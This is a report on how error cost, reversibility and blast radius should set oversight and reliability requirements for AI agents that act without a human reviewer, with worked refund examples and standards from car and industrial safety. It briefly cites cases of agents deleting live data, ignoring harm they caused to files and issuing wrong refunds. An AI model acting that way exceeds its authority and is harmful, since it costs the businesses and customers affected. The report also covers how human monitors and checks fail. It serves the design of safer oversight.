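# Assistive and autonomous operational AI agents: how error cost and reversibility should change safety requirements

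## What changes when nobody corrects an agent's output

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it take actions. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent by its tools, which let it run code, call other programs and send messages. People review the work of many agents. A programmer, for example, asks for a change, reads the agent's draft, and accepts or rejects it. Other agents issue refunds, change the settings of a running website or prescribe medicine without anyone checking each action before it takes effect.

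An assistive agent is an AI agent whose output a person reviews before it affects anything outside a workspace where people can undo changes. An operational agent acts in the world without a person approving each action. The same error might waste a few minutes when an assistive agent makes it and lose a great deal of money when an operational one does. How much their safety requirements should differ depends on how much harm an error does, whether anyone can undo it, and how many people it affects.

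### How a language model takes an action

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers let it act by giving it tools, which are operations such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund. Each tool has a name, a description and a fixed format for its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the process. The model receives the user's request and the list of tools, then outputs a structured request, for instance to run the refund tool on order 48213 for 30 dollars. Software outside the model runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation, and the model uses that result to make another request or write its final answer.

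Developers decide what happens between an agent's request and its execution. They can have their software run every request immediately. They can add an enforced limit, which is a restriction applied by software outside the model that the agent cannot waive, such as a ceiling of 100 dollars per refund. Or they can add an approval gate, where the agent must stop until a person permits the next action. Developers do not control this step for a few tools, such as web search, because Anthropic runs them on its own servers, and the result usually exists by the time the developer's software sees the request.

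A company can use the same model to draft code for review and, with different tools, to pay out refunds unattended. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, separate the model from the software around it, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. A strong model may have no authority to act, and a careless company can give a weak one broad credentials, so a risk assessment has to cover all four. In the traffic that Anthropic sampled, software engineering accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce for a few percent each. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) points out that a fault in a widely used model turns up in every agent built on it.

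### When a person can correct an error

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve or carry out an action before it takes effect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term to aviation, where the person had to prevent unintended harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's responses help to train the model. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a clearer test, under which a human is in the loop if the process yields no decision without that person's contribution. A human check can meet this test and still have a low catch rate, which is the share of wrong actions it stops before harm is done.

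Oversight in which a person watches the agent run and can interrupt it is usually called human-on-the-loop. Baum and Laux compare the person to a switch, since the process runs by default and the person can redirect it. If the reviewer is away, an action that needs sign-off waits, while one with a ten-minute veto window goes ahead, even though the two may look alike on a screen. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) describes the monitor as someone who follows alerts or a dashboard and steps in only on exceptions. In the public collection of agent loops it examined, 36% included human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive or financial, reached outsiders or affected live systems.

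A review can come days after a decision and still precede its effect, as when a company holds a week's decisions until someone reviews them on Friday. Once a decision has taken effect, a person can read the logs and repair what is repairable, but only if somebody notices the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents harmed or exposed files. In reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. In reports that recorded the user's reaction, 83% noticed at once and 10% only later. These figures probably overstate how often people notice harm, because those users owned the files and harm that nobody notices goes unreported.

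Sometimes nobody can correct the action. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes in an emergency, too fast for anyone to intervene. People can set the trigger distance beforehand and revise it later, but a revision affects only future braking.

One setting can change an agent from assistive to operational, even though the model stays the same. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They had moved from approving the agent's actions to monitoring them. That shift makes the agent operational when its commands reach beyond a workspace where the user can undo changes.

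For agents in general, Anthropic estimated that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way and that 0.8% were irreversible. Claude made these classifications from single calls, and a human could be in the loop "in some way" without having to approve the call. The sample had just under a million calls, so 0.8% would be about 8,000 irreversible actions.

### Error cost, reversibility and blast radius

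Error cost is the total loss from a wrong action, including repair costs and harm to third parties. The error cost and the chance of an error together determine how much a check is worth. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains after all checks and recovery measures.

Reversibility is how fully, how easily and for how long someone can undo an action's effects. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) distinguish five degrees of reversibility in *Can You Undo It?*, which the table lists with everyday examples.

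| Degree | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Looking up an order |
| Restorable | The agent can put a recorded earlier state back, and no outsider has seen the change | Editing a private file that has a saved copy |
| Compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Booking a ticket that the buyer can cancel for a fee |
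| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Shutting down a service that others use |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending a private record to a stranger |

Restoring and compensating are easy to confuse when money is involved. A shop that charges a customer twice and repays her three days later has taken a compensating action, which offsets an earlier effect that nobody can erase. She has her money back, but her rent payment may have bounced in the meantime. An injury from a wrongly prescribed drug is even harder to offset. The patient may receive money, which courts call compensation, but it does not restore a lost kidney. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a framework for scoring the risks that agents take, accordingly assesses both whether anyone can restore the data and whether anyone can reverse the consequences.

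Researchers disagree about how reversible a sent email is. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) adapts the idea of compensation from database theory and classes a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi treat intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible even if someone deletes the stored message, since its readers may already know what it contained. Each view fits some emails, because the class depends on the content as well as on the tool. A correction is usually enough to fix a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help a customer whose medical history has gone to the wrong address.

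Restoring a saved copy of a file can erase later work along with an agent's mistake. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed another paragraph, and the testers then restored the saved copy. This removed both changes in all four versions of the file. A procedure that merged the changes kept the second writer's edit, but it had to leave the conflict unresolved when both edits fell on the same line.

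Whether an agent's mistake can be undone depends as much on the setting as on the action. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small language models risky tasks on nine database systems. Agents doing this kind of work have already deleted companies' live data. With default settings, protected records were never permanently lost in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, but they were in 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite. The gap partly reflects the test itself, which cleared the MySQL log that might otherwise have been used to rebuild the data, but this rather supports the general point, since a company can also switch off or clear its logs.

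An error's severity is separate from its reversibility. A misspelt greeting in a sent email cannot be undone but hardly matters, while a hospital system outage may do serious harm before someone restores the system six hours later.

Blast radius is how many systems, people or records a single wrong action can affect. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) also includes accounts and dollars. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it more practically as everything one mistake can reach before someone must give a new authorisation. By that definition, the agent's credentials and permissions determine the blast radius, and a warning in its instructions does not reduce it.

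### The same mistake in two refund agents

Customers of a hypothetical online shop can return one item from a larger order, and the shop owes them the price of that item. An agent confuses the item price with the order total.

In one version, the agent is assistive and edits the shop's refund code. It submits a proposed change that shows the old and new lines side by side. A reviewer sees that the new line refunds the whole order and rejects the change, so the error has wasted ten minutes. Zhu and Cai explain that software suits this arrangement because the agent can work in an isolated copy, tests catch some faults, and version control, which stores every earlier state of the code, often lets the team revert a bad change. The tests cover only part of what the code should do, which is one reason to have the reviewer.

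In the other version the agent is operational and issues the refunds itself. Over a weekend after a sale it handles 4,000 returns. It refunds the whole order, which averages 90 dollars, instead of the returned item, which averages 30. The average overpayment is 60 dollars, and by Monday the shop has overpaid 240,000 dollars. It can ask for the money back. Some customers will pay, others will argue, and some will go overdrawn if the shop reclaims the money without warning. Even if the shop recovers all of it, staff time and lost goodwill add to the error cost.

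Wrong charges and refunds are realistic mistakes for an agent to make. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested 15 models in a simulated customer-service job and found that these were the most common violation across all of them, although the newest models broke the rules much less often.

Each refund in the example affects only one account, and none looks alarming on its own. The mistake reached 4,000 accounts because the agent didn't need new authorisation to continue. If it had needed authorisation after every 200 refunds, and somebody had then checked properly, the overpayment would have stopped at 12,000 dollars. The shop could also have restricted the agent to operating conditions, which are the stated circumstances in which the shop has shown the agent to be safe and allows it to act. For example, it could have limited the agent to single-item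 orders, where the confusion does no damage.

The reviewer of the code change knew much that nobody had written down. She had context, such as the fact that customers often return one item of several. She knew the intended target, and would have objected just as quickly to a correct change meant for the test copy but aimed at the live shop. She also had a sense of scale. A clerk who usually sees 150 returns in a weekend would question the 300th, long before the 4,000th. The reviewer also had the authority to stop the change, and the company had someone who could explain the result to the finance department. The overpaid customers are owed an explanation too. Zhu and Cai observe that affected people may never have delegated anything to the agent, and need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

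### Four positions

Researchers and developers disagree about what should take this reviewer's place.

- Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with autonomy, since an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable on its own.
- Others would keep a person's approval for costly and irreversible actions, and Mitchell and colleagues, who regard human oversight as critical for such actions, want developers to design agents around the attention it demands.
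- A third view puts enforced limits, automated checks and recovery in place of routine approval, a direction that Anthropic took with Claude Code in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.
- The remaining position rejects the division by type of agent, because coding agents already run commands on live systems, as Kaya and colleagues note of databases, and would attach the requirements to each action instead.

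## How error cost and reversibility decide when to check an action

The same calculation works for all four positions, because they differ mostly in the numbers that go into it. A check is worth making if the harm it prevents, on average, outweighs the time and effort it takes. The harm prevented depends on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its errors the check catches, and how much harm an uncaught error does.

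### What a check saves and what it leaves

Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, c the catch rate, L the loss from a wrong action and k the cost of checking one action. Without a check, the expected loss per action is p·L. A check removes a share c of that loss, so it pays for itself when

p·c·L > k

and it leaves a residual risk of p·(1 − c)·L.

Reversibility enters through L. If someone can undo a share r of the errors at a cost of u each, and each of the others costs D, then

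L = r·u + (1 − r)·D

Suppose that 2% of the agent's outputs in the online shop example are wrong. In the assistive version, a faulty code change costs 20 dollars to fix, because the shop's tests and usual review find it before release. An extra check that costs 2 dollars and catches 80% of errors would save an average of 0.02 × 0.8 × 20 = 0.32 dollars per change, so the shop should not add it. If the faulty code would reach customers, L would be more than 20 dollars, because it would have to include the wrong refunds.

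In the operational version, the agent pays refunds in batches. The shop can reverse half of the wrong batches for $200 each, and the other half cost it $100,000 each, so L is $50,100. The table gives the results in dollars per change or batch.

| Case | Expected loss with no check | Cost of the check | Loss the check prevents | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change, 80% catch rate | 0.40 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
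| Live batch, 80% catch rate | 1,002 | 50 | about 802 | about 200 |
| Live batch, 14% catch rate | 1,002 | 50 | about 140 | about 862 |

Even a reviewer who misses 86% of the wrong batches prevents losses worth almost three times the cost of the check, and a catch rate of 5% would break even. But a check can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. If the shop runs one batch a day and errors are independent, the better reviewer leaves about a 52% chance of at least one 100,000-dollar loss in a year, and the worse one about 96%. Only measuring real reviewers can show which catch rate to expect. The inequality also compares checking only with not checking. A shop facing those odds might do better to keep the agent off live payments.

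*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) ranks reversibility as the most important criterion for automating an action, because it "converts an error into a cost". In the refund example, if the shop could reverse 90% of wrong batches instead of half, the expected loss without any check would fall from 1,002 dollars to about 204, roughly what the better reviewer achieves. At 99%, the 50-dollar check would prevent only about 19 dollars of loss, so it would cost more than it saved. Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an action that it can only compensate for, nothing it does later can avoid the cost of compensating. They conclude that developers have to change the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default or by moving irreversible steps to the end. The shop could hold each batch for a day before sending the money.

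Companies may find r hard to estimate. Waghmare and Sufi point out that an audit log can fully record an earlier state without giving the agent or its user a way to restore it. Sufi rated 148 tools on the pair's five-degree scale, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Of these ratings, 75 matched the pair's draft list, 67 put the tool in a harder-to-undo class than the list did, and six put it in an easier one. A company's first estimate of r could easily be too optimistic in the same way.

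### When to act, ask or do nothing

An agent can also use its own uncertainty to decide whether to involve a person. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) works out such a rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask the user first, or do nothing.

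Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, which is a number for how good it is. If q is the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of acting is

q·u(act, wanted) + (1 − q)·u(act, unwanted)

and the expected utility of doing nothing has the same form. The two are equal at one value of q. If we measure both outcomes against doing nothing, that threshold is the cost of an unwanted action divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of a wanted one. An action that costs nine times as much when it is wrong as it gains when it is right therefore needs a probability above 90%.

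Asking the user usually falls between acting and doing nothing in value. It is worse than acting if the user wants the action, because it interrupts them, but better if they don't. This gives two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

Suppose that paying a refund the shop owes is worth 10 dollars in goodwill, paying one it does not owe costs 90 dollars, and asking a clerk who is always right costs 2 dollars. The agent should do nothing if the probability that the shop owes the refund is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and about 98%, and pay if it is higher. If a wrong refund cost 900 dollars, the upper threshold would rise to about 99.8% and the lower one would stay at 20%. The upper threshold follows from the earlier inequality with a catch rate of 1, since asking is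 better than paying when the probability of error times the loss exceeds 2 dollars.

The thresholds also change with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting, and that doing nothing is worse when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves. They could also edit its guesses before saving an appointment, so its mistakes were easy to correct. *Value of Information* (2026) applies the same reasoning to language-model agents, which should ask a question when the answer is likely to improve the final action enough to outweigh the burden of asking.

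Reviewers and automated checks are sometimes wrong, so a check may not make a high-stakes action safe enough to take. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that remembers a customer's address from 60 days ago. The agent can send routine printed documents to that address unchecked, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline if it cannot. The memory is equally reliable in both cases. The paper shows that as the loss from an error rises, the best choice moves from proceeding to checking, and then to declining without a check.

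Suppose that an action has a 2% chance of being wrong, a 2-dollar check gives the right answer 80% of the time, and declining costs 10 dollars. The agent should then proceed if an error would cost less than about 258 dollars, check if it would cost between 258 and 1,470 dollars, and decline above that. The simple inequality would have it start checking at 125 dollars. That figure is too low because a check that is wrong 20% of the time also blocks many good actions, and k has to include that cost. Above 1,470 dollars, declining is better than checking because an action that passes the check still has about a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

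Wang and colleagues built a gate on this principle and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools. An agent that ran every available check had a harmful rate of about 24% at the gate. Their gate reduced this to 0% and used about 60% of the resources for checking, although a broader measure of harm was still 7%. It also let only 44% of actions proceed, compared with 63% for the agent that ran every check, so part of the reduction in harm came from declining more actions.

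### The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

An agent that cannot get a reliable answer now may be able to get one later. Two economics papers, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974), show what the chance to learn later is worth. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would permanently destroy public forest. A planner who waits can still build the road later, and may by then know more about the forest's value. Planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their average values, and ignore what they might learn, therefore choose the irreversible option too readily.

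Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as the expected value of choosing after learning the facts minus the value of the best choice based on today's averages. This difference is never negative, and it does not depend on risk aversion.

Suppose an agent can save 10 dollars in storage by deleting an old file, but there is a 1% chance that someone needs the file, in which case losing it costs 5,000 dollars. Deleting it has an expected value of 10 − 50 = −40 dollars, so an agent that must choose now should keep the file and gain nothing. Suppose the agent can instead quarantine the file for 1 dollar. Nobody can open a quarantined file, so anyone who needs it will complain, and the agent can then restore it. If the quarantine reveals for certain whether anyone needs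 the file, the agent deletes it 99% of the time and gains 0.99 × 10 − 1 = 8.90 dollars on average. In Fisher's terms, the information is worth 9.90 dollars before the cost of getting it.

Waiting can be better even when acting at once looks profitable. If the chance that someone needs the file is 0.1%, deleting it immediately is worth $5 on average, while quarantining it is worth $8.99. The agent should delete the file immediately only if that chance is below about 1 in 5,000. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) stresses that Arrow and Fisher never claimed irreversible actions are always wrong. Irreversibility lowers the benefit of acting now, but sometimes enough benefit remains to justify acting.

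*Metis AI* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and warns that systems built to maximise expected value will underweight the benefit of waiting, because they treat a decision as a single calculation. The warning is fair for an agent that can only delete or keep. It is less persuasive as an objection to expected value, since the calculation above uses expected value and gives the right answer once quarantine is an option. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, a guide for policy analysts, makes the same point about its own worked example. Developers can fix much of the problem by giving agents a way to wait, such as quarantine, that has little downside.

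Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. People learn little from keeping a tax record in quarantine for a month if the company needs it once in seven years. Delay can also do damage, as the OECD notes about climate policy. An agent that holds back a repair during an outage leaves customers without service. Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of offshore oil, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to extract, which strengthens the case for drilling a few. Similarly, the shop could pay 20 refunds and inspect them before it pays the other 3,980.

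Economists have also argued about how widely the result holds. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) defends it against earlier papers that found exceptions when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much capital a firm should buy. That dispute hardly affects deletions or payments, because these are all-or-nothing choices, which the 1974 results cover.

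### When a person should take back control

The calculations so far treat each action separately, but an agent's errors can lead to more errors. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then rely on the misleading result. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this situation with a rate of expected incidents that rises after each incident and then falls back over time.

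The first question was whether past incidents help predict new ones. One dataset held 163 recorded sessions of coding agents, and the other held 950 test runs in which agents made 9,017 decisions and failed at 270 of them. In both, a model with the incident history predicted held-out failures better than a matched model without it. The evidence is preliminary, since the first test set contained only 52 incidents and the labels were provisional.

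They then simulated a project that a supervisor can run in two ways. Under human control, which costs more, a person directs the work and chooses how carefully to check the AI's contributions. Under autonomous operation, a fixed AI policy does the work with only a small automatic safeguard. The supervisor tries to maximise the project's benefits minus the costs of operation, checking, instability and handovers. A learned policy that used the incident history scored better than permanent autonomy or permanent human control. In the trajectory they show, the pressure for a human takeover rises after incidents, and checking and human control relax after a quiet period.

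The best amount of human control depended heavily on how strongly errors led to further errors. In runs that began under autonomous operation, people were in charge for 0.9% of the time when this effect was half its baseline strength, 46% at baseline and 74% at one and a half times baseline. The fixed cost of human work mattered about as much. When it rose from 75% to 125% of baseline, the human share fell from 76% to 14%, and the average number of incidents per run rose from 5.1 to 6.2. Allowing more incidents because human work has become more expensive is optimal for cost but may be wrong for safety.

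Yan and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that checking makes errors less likely to spread. They also assumed that the supervisor sees incidents promptly. Nobody at the shop noticed the wrong refunds until Monday, so an incident record would have been empty all weekend, and a supervisor relying on it would have had no reason to step in. The model also has no emergency stop. The supervisor can make a takeover more likely but cannot choose when it happens, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that critical incidents may need an immediate override.

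### Where expected cost misleads

A company rarely knows p for a new agent. The agent's own confidence is a poor substitute because language models tend to be overconfident, and Wang and colleagues use it only as one input among several. A rough estimate of p is often enough to decide whether to check. The 50-dollar check on refund batches, for example, is worth its cost at any error rate above about 1 in 800. The residual risk depends much more on the exact value of p. With the better reviewer, it is about 20 dollars per batch if p is 0.2% and about 1,000 dollars if p is 10%. An estimate that justifies a check may therefore be too rough to justify letting the agent run.

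Correlated errors can make the worst case far worse without changing the average loss. Suppose each of the shop's 4,000 weekend refunds has an independent 2% chance of being 60 dollars too high. The shop then loses about 4,800 dollars every weekend. If there is instead a 2% chance that one misunderstanding affects all 4,000, the expected loss is still 4,800 dollars, but the shop loses nothing on most weekends and 240,000 dollars on about one in 50. Checking a handful of refunds would catch the second kind of fault but do little about the first. Checks can also share a weakness. Two independent reviewers who each catch 80% of wrong batches together miss 4%, but two with the same blind spots miss 20%, the same as one reviewer alone. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore allows automation only if the check is independent of the model that acts.

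Averages also hide losses that a company cannot survive. A wrong batch costs 50,100 dollars on average, but each one costs either 200 or 100,000. A shop with 80,000 dollars in reserve would go bankrupt at the first 100,000-dollar loss, before savings on later batches could help. In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) extend Horvitz's choice to language-model agents and add a ceiling on the probability of a severe loss, much as industrial safety standards limit the rate of dangerous failures. An action above the ceiling is not allowed, however large its expected benefit. With the better reviewer, each refund batch has a 0.2% chance of an uncaught 100,000-dollar loss. If the ceiling were 0.1%, the shop would have to catch at least 90% of wrong batches or make a larger share of batches reversible.

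Finally, L is the sum of everyone's losses, and those who bear them may not be those who gain. The shop saves 50 dollars when it skips a check, but a customer bears part of the harm if the shop wrongly debits her account. Even if the total is favourable, she may not have agreed to the risk. Tang and colleagues also treat permission as a strict condition, so an agent without verified authority may ask for it but may not act, whatever the expected benefit. Their rule concerns the permission of the person the agent serves, here the shop, which can accept a risk to its own money but not on the customer's behalf.

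## The case for stricter engineering requirements as human correction disappears

When a company removes the reviewer, the catch rate c falls to zero. The residual risk then rises from p·(1 − c)·L to p·L, unless the company also makes errors rarer or less harmful. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want reliability requirements to rise with autonomy. Engineers who build cars, industrial safety systems and medical devices faced this problem earlier, and their standards specify how much stricter a requirement should become.

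### What 90% success means with and without a reviewer

Coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability, which Rabanser and colleagues attribute to the people who review the assistants' output. If one output in ten is wrong, a programmer can discard the bad drafts, but an agent that issues 4,000 refunds unattended gets 400 of them wrong.

The reliability an unattended agent needs depends on how many errors the reviewer it replaces would have caught. If an agent is wrong 10% of the time and a reviewer catches 80% of its errors, 2% of its outputs are uncaught errors. An agent without a reviewer must be right 98% of the time to match that. The requirement rises to 99.9% if the reviewer catches 99% of errors and falls to 91.4% if the reviewer catches 14%. The case for a much higher standard therefore assumes that reviewers catch most errors. If they don't, the assistive agent was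 less safe than it looked and needs stricter requirements too.

The pattern of failures also matters. If all of an agent's errors occur on orders with several items, the shop can keep the agent off those orders and let it handle the rest. If the errors fall on different orders each time, no such restriction helps. Rabanser and colleagues therefore suggest that each company set its own minimum scores for both consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to live work.

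### How the car standard counts the driver

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, has a procedure for choosing such minimums. Engineers list the hazards a failure could cause and rate each on three scales. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a report for the US road safety regulator, reproduces the scales.

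Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and rates how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, such as driving at speed. Controllability runs from C0 to C3 and rates how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, where D is the strictest, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. At higher levels, the manufacturer must use more demanding design and test methods and assessors with greater independence.

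The table gives the levels for hazards of the highest severity, S3.

| Exposure | C1: simply controllable | C2: normally controllable | C3: difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1: very low | QM | QM | A |
| E2: low | QM | A | B |
| E3: medium | A | B | C |
| E4: high | B | C | D |

Suppose a fault makes a car drift out of its lane at motorway speed, and the engineers rate it S3 and E4. The system needs level B if drivers can easily steer back, level C if correcting the drift is harder but most drivers would manage, and level D if most could not. Losing a driver who could easily correct the fault therefore raises the required level by two steps, as much as raising the exposure from low to high.

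An annex to ISO 26262 gives rough percentages for controllability. A hazard is C1 if at least 99% of drivers could usually avoid the harm, C2 if at least 90% could, and C3 if fewer could. A reviewer's catch rate is not quite the same as a driver's chance of avoiding a crash, but by this measure the better reviewer in the refund example, who catches 80% of wrong batches, would put the hazard in C3. That reviewer would not justify relaxing the shop's requirements, even though the 50-dollar check saves it about 800 dollars a batch.

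Requirements should rise with autonomy only where an error could do real harm. A hazard that injures nobody gets no level, even if nobody can control it, and one that causes at most moderate injuries never needs more than level B. Likewise, an unattended agent that sorts a company's newsletters would need little more than ordinary quality control.

Brewer and colleagues applied the method to lane centering, which steers a car to keep it in its lane. They considered 48 driving scenarios and repeated the assessment for different levels of automation. Four of the five hazards, including an unexpected shutdown, needed level B with an attentive driver and level D without one. The fifth, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, needed level D in every case, presumably because even an attentive driver has little time to react. Similarly, when an agent's commands run as soon as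 it issues them, even someone watching closely has little time to intervene.

Unintended sideways movement gets level B if the brakes cause it, because the driver can still steer, but level D if the steering causes it. Brewer and colleagues add that other vehicle systems can also improve controllability if they are sufficiently independent of the one that fails. Similarly, a payment system that lets the shop cancel refunds for 24 hours could justify less strict requirements for an operational agent, provided that someone or something detects the error in time and the agent cannot switch off the delay.

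### Who has to respond when the automation fails

Engineers also need to know who must respond to a failure. The car industry specifies this using the levels of driving automation defined in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2026). At Levels 1 and 2, the system supports steering, speed or both, and the driver supervises continually. At Level 3, the car drives itself under defined conditions, but a person must take over after an alert or an evident malfunction. At Level 4, the car can also reduce risk under those conditions without a person taking over. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human could. The level depends on which features are switched on, so the same car can operate at several levels. Similarly, changing one setting can turn an assistive agent into an operational one.

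These levels describe the role the designers intend for the driver, so a driver who ignores the road at Level 1 still has the role of driver. SAE International accordingly says that J3016 is not a safety standard. Companies should be careful about borrowing its categories for agents, because an organisation chart may list a clerk as the reviewer of every refund even if the clerk approves them all unread.

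Brewer and colleagues split Level 2 in two, according to whether the car's design ensures that the driver stays attentive. They cite simulator studies in which less than an hour of automated driving slowed drivers' braking responses by 0.8 to 1.5 seconds. Railways had a similar problem with alerters, which stop a train unless the driver responds to a regular prompt. Alerters greatly reduced accidents, but some drivers learned to reset them in a light sleep. The report suggests presuming that the operator is not engaged unless a reliable mechanism verifies that they are. A click on an approval button is weaker evidence that an AI agent's operator is engaged than a correct answer about what the action will do.

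Once the system has to respond, designers must specify where it can operate. A driver who meets unexpected snow can slow down or turn back. An automated car needs stated operating conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather, a way to recognise when it is about to leave them, and a safe response when that happens. SAE International (2016) calls this response the fallback, and defines it as either continuing to drive or reaching a "minimal risk condition", such as a stop at the roadside. It treats driving and the fallback as distinct functions because a system that can drive may not be able to perform the fallback.

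Switching off an automated system may be safe at low levels of automation but dangerous at high ones. In the lane-centering study, an immediate shutdown was acceptable only when an attentive driver could take the wheel. At Level 3, the system had to give the driver enough notice before shutting down, and at Levels 4 and 5 it might have to steer to the side of the road or stop in the lane with its hazard lights on. Keeping control of the car after a fault takes extra equipment. A car with two controllers can detect that their outputs differ and shut down, while a car with three can ignore the output that doesn't match the other two and keep steering, provided the steering motors also survive the fault.

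Operational agents also need a safe stopping state, because there may be no one present to correct a failure. A programmer can discard an assistive agent's half-finished draft, but an operational agent that stops halfway through moving customer accounts to a new database may leave some customers in both databases and others in neither. Its designers have to decide in advance whether it should finish the current transfer, restore the old state or lock the affected accounts until someone arrives. Three copies of the same language model would also be a poor substitute for three independently designed controllers, since the copies would be prone to the same errors.

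Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, propose a comparable ladder for agents that run computer networks and cloud services. They define each rung as

A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k)

where the first two terms are the tools that the agent may use to read information and to make changes, and G_k is the set of gates that it cannot bypass. A low rung might let the agent read logs, a middle one draft a configuration change, and a higher one apply the change to a few machines at first. Each rung also comes with a contract that specifies the evidence required, a budget for actions, the duty to roll back a bad change, and the records that the operator must keep. This is more useful to a company than a single label such as "autonomous", because an engineer can check the list against the agent's actual permissions.

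### Failure rates in industry and categories in medicine

ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, grew out of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. IEC 61508 concerns safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* calls the IEC 61508 safety levels one-dimensional because they involve only the probability of failure, while the ISO 26262 levels combine three ratings.

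The standard has one scale for functions needed no more than once a year and another for functions that operate more often or continuously. The third column of the table converts the first scale into a catch rate, and the last column shows how long a function at the upper limit of its band would run, on average, before a dangerous failure.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed | Equivalent catch rate | Dangerous failures per hour, in frequent or continuous use | Average time to a dangerous failure |
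|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 90% to 99% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 99% to 99.9% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 110 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% to 99.99% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% to 99.999% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 years |

A function qualifies for level 4 if its failure probability is below 1 in 10,000. Rabanser and colleagues cite a probability below 1 in 100,000, but that figure is the bottom of the level 4 band.

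A reviewer who catches 80% of errors falls short of even level 1 of IEC 61508. In the refund example, this reviewer has a 0.2% chance each day of missing a wrong batch that the shop cannot reverse, or an average of one miss every 500 days (12,000 hours). Level 1 requires an average of at least 100,000 hours between failures, so these misses would be about eight times too frequent. The standard is meant for dangers to people and the environment, so the shop does not have to meet it. The comparison is more relevant to an agent that prescribes medicine or controls a power supply.

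The failure rates apply best to hardware, which wears out at random. Software repeats the same fault whenever the same conditions arise, so IEC 61508 prescribes stricter development methods at each level instead of requiring engineers to calculate a failure rate for it. ISO 26262 goes further by separating a hazard's risk level from the failure rate of components. The Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, lists this separation among the standard's strengths. It also helps with agents, because a company can decide how dangerous an action is before it knows how often the agent gets it wrong.

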